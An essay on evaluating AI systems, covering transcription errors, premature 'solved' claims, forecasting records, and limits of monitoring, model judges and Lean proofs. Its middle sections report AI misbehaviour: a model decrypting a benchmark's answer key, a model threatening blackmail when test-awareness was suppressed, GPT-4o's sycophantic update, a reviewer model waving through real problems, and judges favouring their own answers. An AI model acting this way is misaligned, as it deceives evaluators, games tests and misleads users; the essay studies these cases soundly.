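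A language model tends to produce real words. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, tested nine tools on the 317-page report of a Canadian inquiry into a mass shooting that began in Portapique, Nova Scotia. Most of the tools that used language models changed the report's meaning somewhere.

| Tool | Printed | Output | How often |
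|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR | Portapique | Portuguese | In all five runs |
| Marker | denturist | dentist | In all seven runs |
| PaddleOCR | disserved | dissolved | In at least one of five runs |
| Equalify Reflow | Highway 4 | Highway 2 | In one of five runs |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | Mae (a surname) | Mac | In the one run with the original instructions |

No spelling checker would flag any of these errors, and a reader without the original page would have little reason to doubt the text. Repeating the run would reveal the wrong highway number, which was correct in the other four runs, but not the change involving the dentist, which Marker made every time.

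The models also corrected the report's own mistakes, such as "theme" where the writer meant "them". Many users would welcome that, but it is a fault when transcribing a legal record or a quotation. Beyene and Dancy also cite a study in which GPT-4o read Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries. Its output looked suitably old, but 59% of its errors involved characters that didn't belong to the manuscript's period.

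Missing text can be even harder to see than a wrong word. In one example from PureDocBench, a model reading a table of environmental, social and governance ratings left out the label "Social" and its weight of 25%, but kept the labels on either side and all three scores. Checking each line of the output against the page would not reveal the gap, because every remaining line is correct. A reviewer would have to look for each item on the page in the output, which is tedious for 2,000 rows.

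Simple checks catch some of these errors. Adding up the numbers reveals a missing 25% in a table whose weights should total 100%, or a missing row in a statement that prints a total. These checks fail when the document has no total, or when the wrong value is a name or an account number. A test with an answer key finds a missing row as easily as a garbled one, as long as the key is right. The DAISY Consortium first used the text stored in the PDF as its key, and 3.34% of the words in Gemini's version seemed to be wrong. Nearly all of those differences were faults in the stored text, which had "COvID" for "COVID" and kept the hyphens in words split across lines.

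### Where the task is solved in practice

After these corrections, Gemini had made four real changes in about 70,000 words. When the DAISY Consortium told it to copy the text exactly, including any mistakes, it made zero to two changes per run. FineReader 14, a traditional OCR program with no language model, made one error in about 68,000 words once it had the right language settings. The test covered a single cleanly printed report and left out tables and short paragraphs. Still, these error rates are far below 30 a page, and it seems fair to call the task solved for most purposes when the text is modern printed prose.

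Other narrow uses qualify. Search can work on newspaper archives even when the text is full of mistakes. *Lessons from a Decade of Document AI Work* describes even the older fixed-position systems as fast, cheap and surprisingly accurate if the forms never changed and the scans were decent. An invoice reader that returns only the total from clean PDFs may well belong in this group. People who expect the need for testing to fade can point to all of these cases.

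### What "solved" would have to mean

People make mistakes too, so a task can count as solved even if software sometimes gets it wrong. Tanner and colleagues asked their typists for 99.98% accuracy rather than 100%, even with two people typing each passage. The engineer found that some of a model's apparent errors were really errors in the records people had typed. A fair standard is that the software, together with whoever checks it, does the job at least as well as the people it replaces, at an acceptable cost.

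The engineer recommends measuring this by coverage, which is the share of documents the system handles without a person, and straight-through accuracy, which is how often it is right on those documents. NIST's best census system had 50% coverage and about 94% accuracy on the fields it kept, which was too low to call the task solved.

Suppose the invoice company receives 10,000 invoices a month and can set its reader in two ways. Having a clerk check an invoice costs $1, and for simplicity we assume the clerk catches every error.

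| Setting | Handled without a person | Right on those | Wrong payments | Invoices for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 99.5% | about 48 | 500 |
| Cautious | 70% | 99.95% | about 4 | 3,000 |

If a wrong payment costs $10, the bold setting costs about $975 a month in total and the cautious one $3,035. If a wrong payment costs $1,000, the bold setting costs $48,000 and the cautious one $6,500. So one company could consider the reader a solution while another considers the same reader a liability. The cautious setting also works only if the reader can identify which invoices it is likely to get wrong. On GAIA, the most accurate agent that the Princeton researchers tested could barely identify its own likely errors.

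Anyone who claims that extraction is solved should therefore specify the documents, the fields, the share of documents that goes to a person, and how often the rest come out entirely right. The invoice company might claim that its reader gets every field right on more than 99.9% of the printed invoices from current suppliers that it handles alone. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 3,000 such invoices without an error. If a supplier starts sending photographs, the claim doesn't cover them, and the company would need a new sample.

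## Forecasts for other tasks, too fast and too slow

People have declared document extraction solved too early several times, but one task can't show whether such mistakes are common across AI tasks. Famous examples from other fields include Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the driverless-car deadlines of the 2010s, and Microsoft's claim that its software recognised speech as well as people. Forecasters have also often underestimated AI. Since early 2025, it has mostly improved faster than they expected, above all in mathematics.

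### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts the ten-year deadline at November 2026, so it has just passed.

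Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast that AI would take over the reading of scans was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals would use the technology, which Hinton knew less about.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, writes that radiologists are still in demand. But demand for radiologists is a poor measure of how well AI reads scans, because a hospital might need just as many radiologists even if its AI were excellent. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.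 Doctors also order more scans when results come back faster, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

The forecast quickly came true on tests for some kinds of scan. According to Mousa, a 2017 model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

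Good test results can also disappear once doctors start using a tool. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) more accurately with software that marked suspicious areas. US regulators approved this software in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a large study of community clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who worked with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a second group without the software found 68%. Many in the first group seemed to assume that unmarked images showed no cancer, a problem that testing the software alone could not have revealed.

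Even when AI is the better reader, removing the radiologist can make results worse. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules, while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated and the radiologist accepted everything the tool got right, the two together would miss only 0.5%, compared with 5% for the tool alone. The 2004 experiment suggests that people and software don't always work together this well.

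AI has now begun reading some mammograms unattended. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certificate that lets its AI report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads all remaining scans. Vara says it monitors each site continuously and returns the site to full human reading if the results move outside set limits.

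Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a program that called every scan normal would be right 97% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of cleared scans that contain a cancer. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 cleared scans with no missed cancer to show that this share is below one in 10,000, and doctors might not discover a missed cancer until the next screening. Constantin also points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the AI.

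Americans still disagree about how far AI could go in reading scans without a radiologist. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but doesn't allow the company to sell the software. Hinton now says he was right about the direction and wrong about the timing, according to The Decoder.

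### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. That October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Both companies missed their deadlines, and in 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing its self-driving system.

Even if Tesla had made the trip, it would have been weak evidence that the car could drive unattended. By the rule of three, a perfect drive of about 2,800 miles supports a claim of less than one mistake per 930 miles or so. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would make about 13 mistakes a year. Someone at the wheel could keep most of them from causing a crash, but a passenger asleep in the back could not.

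Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so forecasts that driverless taxis would exist somewhere by 2021 were right. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes since then is good evidence that driverless taxis work in the cities where it operates. People who expected them nearly everywhere by the early 2020s were badly wrong about the date.

### Speech recognition

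Microsoft said its system had already matched people at transcribing conversation, so its claim had no deadline. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared the system with professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. When strangers discussed a set topic, the system got 5.8% of the words wrong and the transcribers 5.9%. When friends and relatives talked freely, the error rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

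Within months, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), a paper from IBM, rejected the claim. The IBM researchers had asked expert transcribers to work carefully, with more chances to listen, and their error rate on the calls between strangers was only 5.1%. Microsoft's next system also reached 5.1% that August, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). If that is the right standard for those calls, the original claim was less than a year early. The mistake was in measuring human error, since nobody disputed the original system's score.

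The system matched people on this test, but that didn't make it dependable. An hour of conversation might contain 9,000 words, so at an error rate of 5.8% the transcript would have about 520 mistakes. Speakers in ordinary use also differ from those in the test. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five companies, including Microsoft, on recorded interviews. On average, the systems got 19% of words wrong for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

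Speech recognition has improved since then, and people now routinely dictate messages and read automatic captions that no transcriber has checked. They can often guess what a wrong word should have been. It is harder to guess the correct drug dose in a doctor's notes, where a wrong number may look as plausible as the right one.

### Chess, where the verdict held

Early forecasts for chess were also too fast. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. It won two games, lost one and drew three, which was weak evidence that it was the better player. But programs kept improving, and for about 20 years no human champion has had a realistic chance against the best of them.

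Someone who downloads a strong chess program today has no reason to test it first. The rules never change, it's easy to see who won, and a lost game does no harm. But developers still test these programs constantly. Volunteers who work on Stockfish, one of the strongest, run thousands of games between the old and new versions to see whether a change helps. So users can stop testing AI systems on a task while developers continue.

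### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

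Some of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most people were more cautious, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

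AI researchers were even further off about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

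Todd's comparison covers a short period in which progress was unusually fast, and it relies heavily on benchmark scores and revenue, which are easy to look up. He had also argued since March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the result suits his case, although he reports his own mistakes.

Another set of forecasts was much closer. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025.

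| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these forecasters had heard about the survey from AI Digest, which follows AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were almost exactly right about the benchmark that Todd underestimated a few months later. How much people underestimate progress therefore depends a great deal on who is asked.

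Even some very bold forecasts were not far off. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of rapid progress that they had helped write. They estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

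### Do benchmark scores run ahead of dependable use?

A popular explanation for this mixed record is that people underestimate how quickly benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how soon those gains will make models dependable in use. Epoch AI quotes a version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the rate sceptics predict.

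| Case | Tests, compared with the forecast | Use, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | About on time for some findings | Much later |
| Driverless cars | No standard test to forecast | Several years later |
| Speech recognition | Parity claimed slightly too early | No forecast |
| FrontierMath | Much sooner than Todd expected, on time for the 2025 survey | No forecast |
| Famous open problems | No separate test | Decades sooner |
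| AI companies' revenue | No separate test | Sooner |

Radiology and driving fit the part about dependable use, while Todd's misses on mathematics and programming fit the part about benchmarks. No case in the table clearly fits both, partly because different people made the bold promises of 2016 and the cautious forecasts of 2025. Speech recognition fits poorly because Microsoft overstated its result on the test itself.

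Mathematics is the clearest counterexample, because useful work followed almost as soon as the high scores arrived. A likely reason is that a mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed attempts, so pass@k is the right measure. A screening programme has to be right about nearly every patient, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. The growth in revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it is also consistent with this explanation, because much of what they buy may be help with work they check themselves, such as programming.

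This suggests that people start using AI soon after its test scores improve if they can easily spot and discard wrong answers, and more slowly if a mistake does harm before anyone notices. But checking can take time. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are real. The overall explanation fits captions, chess, driving and proofs reasonably well, but it's easy to find a pattern in a few cases after the fact. It would be more convincing if somebody used it to predict which tasks people will stop checking by 2028.

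### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the 12 it was tracking. Four of the five had failed, all because progress was slower than predicted, including Hinton's remark and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

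A success rate of one in five is hard to interpret without knowing how the forecasts got onto the list. Suppose 100 people each make a forecast, and half turn out too fast and half too slow. If a forecast that was too fast has a 20% chance of becoming famous and one that was too slow has a 4% chance, then on average ten fast forecasts and two slow ones will become famous. Someone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that forecasters are too optimistic five times out of six, when in fact they were too optimistic half the time.

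There are good reasons to expect a filter like this. A promise of a driverless car by 2021 can be proved wrong in 2021, but a claim that a problem is decades away can usually be proved wrong only if AI solves it early. People also lose interest in correct claims. Few still quote the people who said in 1997 that computers had overtaken humans at chess. The choice of deadline matters too, since the ledger sets Hinton's at 2021, although he had allowed for ten years.

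The history of document extraction has the same weakness. People notice claims that document extraction is solved when harder documents prove them wrong, but nobody counts the offices that bought OCR software and found it good enough. To learn how often such claims are premature, a researcher would have to collect every claim made in, say, 2020, before knowing how any of them turned out. The 2025 survey collected its answers this way, but its questions were about scores and revenue, not whether a task was solved.

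Without such a list, nobody can estimate the chance that the next claim of "solved" is wrong. The famous failures also can't show that people will always need evaluations. An engineer who insists that invoice readers will need regular testing for another 20 years is making the same kind of forecast as the researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous open problem.

The individual cases show what people still needed to know after a good test score. A hospital couldn't predict from CheXNet's result on one set of X-rays how a model would do on its own scanners, and the mammography trials didn't show how doctors would behave once they relied on the software. The need for evidence also grew when companies took people out of the process. US regulators allow IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, to work without a doctor, but it must reject photographs below a set quality and may examine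 only adults not already diagnosed with the eye disease it looks for. According to Mousa, regulators demand more from systems like this because a fault could harm thousands of people before anyone notices.

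## Whether monitoring, user feedback or self-checking can replace tests

Hospitals might learn more about an AI scan reader by watching it at work than from its test scores. People who prefer logs and customer reports to formal tests make much the same argument about AI products in general. Raindrop, which sells monitoring software, writes that the truth "increasingly lives in production", meaning in live use. Others hope that models will check one another's work, or their own.

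Monitoring, user feedback and self-checking can all catch failures that a test set misses. But most of these methods either find failures late or depend on someone who already knows the right answer.

| Method | What it observes | When | Who bears the cost of a failure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Real requests and responses | After release | Customers | Errors that look normal in a log |
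| Live comparison of two versions | What two groups of users do | During a partial release | The group with the worse version | Harm that users don't notice or don't mind |
| User feedback | Complaints and ratings | After a failure | Customers | Problems nobody reports |
| Model judge | Any output | Before or after release | Depends on the timing | Mistakes the judge would make too |
| Proof checker | One proof at a time | Before anyone relies on it | The developer, in wasted attempts | A proof of the wrong statement |

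### What live use shows and hides

Web Directions' *Evals are the new tests* (2026), a report on a developers' conference in Melbourne, describes a fault found only in live use. REA Group, a property company, released an AI feature that summarised listings. The team had refined its prompts carefully, but about 5% of the summaries contained invented details, such as stone benchtops that were really laminate.

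Monitoring real requests also makes it less likely that a model will behave well only because it recognises a test. *Eval Theatre* (2026), a blog post signed "Steve", describes two examples. On two of the 1,266 questions in a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the source code and decrypted the answer key. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers staged a situation meant to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, and it behaved well. When they suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, it threatened blackmail some of the time. Steve doubts that either result matters much for an ordinary business product, but notes that test inputs are usually cleaner than real ones.

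But monitoring doesn't provide known right answers to check outputs against, which Anthropic lists among its drawbacks. A log can record that a summary mentioned a stone benchtop, but someone has to look at the kitchen to know that it was laminate. REA Group ended up building an evaluation system that combined automatic checks, human labels and a model judge. The team matched the judge to the labels and ran it on live summaries. Reported inventions fell to zero, though Yicheng Guo, who presented the work, added that "we don't know what we don't know".

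User feedback has a similar gap. If the invoice reader pays a supplier too little, the supplier will probably complain. If the invoice reader pays too much, the supplier may keep quiet, so a count of complaints will make the invoice reader look more accurate than it is.

Live comparisons are also slow when most errors don't lead to complaints. Suppose the company gives half of its incoming invoices to a reader that gets 6% of totals wrong and half to one that gets 4% wrong. If a clerk checks every total, about 1,900 invoices per reader are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company only counts complaints, and one error in ten leads to a complaint, it has to distinguish a rate of 0.6% from one of 0.4%. That takes about 19,500 invoices per reader, or nearly four months if 10,000 invoices arrive each month. During that time, the worse reader would make about 390 more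 mistakes than the better one.

Live comparisons measure some things that no set of old invoices can, such as whether customers finish what they came to do and return the next week. If the company wants to know those things, it has no good substitute for a live comparison.

A company can also try a new model on real requests without exposing customers to it. In a shadow run, it runs the new invoice reader on this month's invoices alongside the old one but makes no payments from the new reader's output. This works less well for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because a supplier's next message depends on the reply it received. When the two invoice readers disagree, someone still has to decide which was right, and a shadow run graded this way is an evaluation that uses more recent tasks.

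*Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) reports that the software company Zapier turns failures in live use into tests. Zapier still lets real users make the final decision about a new model, because a narrow set of tests can favour the wrong model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI used nearly every method in this dispute on the April 2025 update that it later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran its usual tests, had experts try the model and offered it to a small group of users. The test results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

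OpenAI released the update, which turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It praised users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user comparisons over the experts.

The episode counts against formal tests because none of those in the release process measured sycophancy. Braintrust says the right evals would have prevented the release, and they might have. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but they hadn't made a test for it part of the release process.

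This is at least as strong a reason not to rely on user feedback. The user ratings that Braintrust blames can favour agreeable answers. The live comparison then measured whether users liked the result, and a flattering model will tend to do well on that. A larger group of users would only have shown more precisely how much they liked it. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it judged its invoice reader by how satisfied the suppliers were, since few suppliers object to being overpaid.

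Monitoring worked better. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the model could give many people bad advice within a few days.

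The testers' unease is harder to weigh because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. OpenAI has nevertheless decided that testers' informal concerns can block a release even when user comparisons look good. It also added formal tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

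### How well model judges agree with people

If a model could grade outputs as well as a person, a company could check every live response and might need fewer prepared tests. Model judges are already good at some kinds of grading. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded factual answers from four leading models. It agreed with human graders on 90 to 93% of the answers and ranked the models in the same order. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time on a yes-or-no question about undesirable AI behaviour, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%).

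Results are less consistent across a wider range of tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared LLM judges with people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot from task to task.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found much weaker results when judges had to rate quality on a scale. They used three sets of human ratings, covering short descriptions of code, programmers' notes on their changes, and code readability. To set a fair standard, they measured how closely each person agreed with the rest of the group. Overall, the best judges from the original studies agreed with the group less than a typical person did, although the difference for code readability could have been due to chance.

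Newer models didn't do consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also mostly fell short of the human standard. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't fully explain this. When He and colleagues looked only at code descriptions that all three people had given the same content score, the new models' agreement with those scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had reused instructions written for older models, so better instructions might raise these figures. Still, the results give little support to the idea that judges automatically improve as models do.

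He et al. picked items because particular human raters disagreed about them, so almost anyone outside that group would look good by comparison. AI judges sometimes seemed better than people on these items, but so did a person put in the judge's place.

Agreement among judges can also be misleading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three models with three human examiners on 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Agreement was higher among the models than among the examiners, but the difference came from three answers on a point that the regulations didn't cover. The models' agreement on those answers doesn't show that they were right, because they may share the same tendencies.

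### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also be unfair to some of the models it grades. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. Every model answered each question, and then every model ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared how an answer did with its own model and with the others:

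```
self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model
```

All eight models ranked their own answers higher, on average, than the other judges did. This self-preference averaged 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their review by doctors, so nobody yet knows which answers were best. But their figures show that the models overrated themselves, whatever the doctors decide. On average, a model placed its own answer above a rival's 65% of the time. When two models each compare their own answer with the other's, only one can be right to prefer its own, so correct judgments would have averaged 50%.

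Hiding the models' names does not seem to reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the researchers revealed the names. It stayed about the same when they removed the grading criteria and asked only for an overall ranking.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models, with no model grading its own answers. Each family still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may be part of the cause. The results were more mixed in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families but a Qwen judge was harsher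 on its own.

Awuni and colleagues also found that when they swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. The judges often preferred whichever answer came first. These were fairly old models, but the result shows why evaluators should present each pair in both orders. Evaluators can also use judges from several model families, although this only partly helps when they are comparing models from all the main companies.

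### Who checks the judge

Before paying invoices, a company might have the invoice reader check its own totals. Suppose the reader gets 600 of 10,000 totals wrong. If the self-check catches 70% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of the correct totals, a clerk has to look at 608 invoices, and the number of mistakes falls from 600 to 180. But the self-check may catch far fewer if the reader misreads the same smudge both times. The company can find out how many it catches only by trying it on invoices with known totals.

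Self-checking improves a system, but the system still needs testing. Steve reports that when Anthropic first used Claude to review work, Claude would find a real problem, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. Developers had to read the logs and correct the instructions several times before Claude graded sensibly.

A judge also has to be tested, and that test needs its own grader. This could go on indefinitely, but in practice it usually stops after one more step, in which people grade a sample of the same outputs and study the cases where the judge disagrees with them. If the judge matches them on 90% of 200 outputs, its true rate of agreement is probably between about 86% and 94%. They should repeat this comparison if the judge, the product or the criteria change.

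The sample also has to contain enough failures. If the invoice reader is right 94% of the time, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect human grader 94% of the time and catch none of the errors. Steve suggests an easy check for this, which is to put back a fault the team has already fixed and see whether the score drops.

The chain of checks ends with whatever determines the right answer. For an invoice total, this is the printed page, which a bookkeeper can reread. For a matter of taste, it's the person responsible for the product, who can be wrong or inconsistent, but adding another judge wouldn't help. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that people would have to grade every output to check a model judge completely, which would leave no reason to have the judge. So companies that use a model judge always accept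 some uncertainty about it.

A few lines of code can sometimes replace the judge. Steve describes an AI coach for people who interview customers. It tended to suggest overly general questions, which nearly always contained words like "usually" or "typically". Searching for those words caught almost everything a human reviewer did. But code can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991. After fixes to the grading and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

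### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics has a much better kind of check. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems precisely. A person or an AI supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Scott Aaronson discusses a new AI proof of a conjecture he helped formulate in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. He hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it came with a Lean certificate and human experts were involved.

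With a checker like this, the AI's error rate matters much less. Suppose an AI finds a valid proof on one attempt in 100 and each attempt costs $5. A proof will then cost about $500 on average. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so nobody relies on them. An invoice reader that was right only 1% of the time would be useless, because the company has no equally reliable way to find the correct totals among the wrong ones.

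The proof checker Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not how likely the AI that wrote it is to prove the next theorem, or whether another AI could do so for $50. A buyer who wants to know that still has to test both AIs on a sample of theorems. But if the buyer only wants one theorem proved and can afford the attempts, no evaluation is necessary.

Formal proof can also cover ordinary software. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how an AI rewrote the compression program zlib and then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for all data under a gigabyte and at every compression level. No set of tests could cover so many inputs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, so the proof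 wasn't the only evidence that it worked.

Someone still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set always reaches a highest value. One faulty Lean version leaves out the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false, so Lean should reject every attempt to prove it. Another requires only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and someone who didn't read the statement carefully might think the real theorem had been proved.

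Mistakes like this are fairly common. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. Four experts compared 494 of its formal statements with the 20 original papers and found that 473 (95.7%) kept the original meaning. Lean had accepted all of the other 21. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about a third of papers with 25 statements would be translated without a mistake.

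Checking the statement is still far easier than checking the proof. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a line or two to state and hundreds of pages to prove. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to check the statement. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses a language model to check the statement too. The model can be wrong about whether a statement matches the paper, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof. Its users still need to evaluate the model to know how often it is wrong.

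For most AI products, good behavior cannot be stated as a theorem and proved. A program can check that the lines on an invoice add up to the total, but nobody can write a formal definition of a good reply to someone looking for an apartment.

### Whether people know what they want before they see it

Husain and Shankar's argument from criteria drift rests largely on one study, in which Shankar and colleagues watched nine experienced developers use a tool for building graders. A model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, without including hashtags. As the developers graded the model's outputs, they added new rules and reinterpreted old ones.

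Two developers first required every item to be a proper noun, then relaxed the rule to most items. Others disagreed about what the ban on hashtags meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. One of the developers said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In a talk reproduced in hamel.dev's *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (2025), Shankar describes an analyst who set out to collect the medications mentioned in conversations between doctors and patients. After seeing some results, the analyst noticed that the conversations always included dosages, and decided to collect those too and leave out over-the-counter drugs.

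Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, and they compare graders to courts, which keep interpreting the law as new cases arrive. Their evidence for this is thin, because each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and most used the same task and an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study shows that criteria change at the start, but it couldn't show whether they would still be changing after a month.

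Some of the drift probably came from the model's faults. Some developers relaxed the rule about proper nouns after seeing what the model returned. A perfect model would have returned only proper nouns, so they would have had no reason to relax it. Developers would still have disagreed about Nike, because that depends on what each of them wanted the list for.

A conversation could settle that. A perfect model could detect the ambiguity, show the developer both versions of the list and let the developer choose the better one. Similarly, if a bill offers 2% off for payment within ten days, an invoice reader could let the bookkeeper choose between the full and discounted totals, then apply that choice from then on. The bookkeeper might need to see examples first, but that isn't an evaluation in the usual sense, because nobody scores the model or repeats the exercise.

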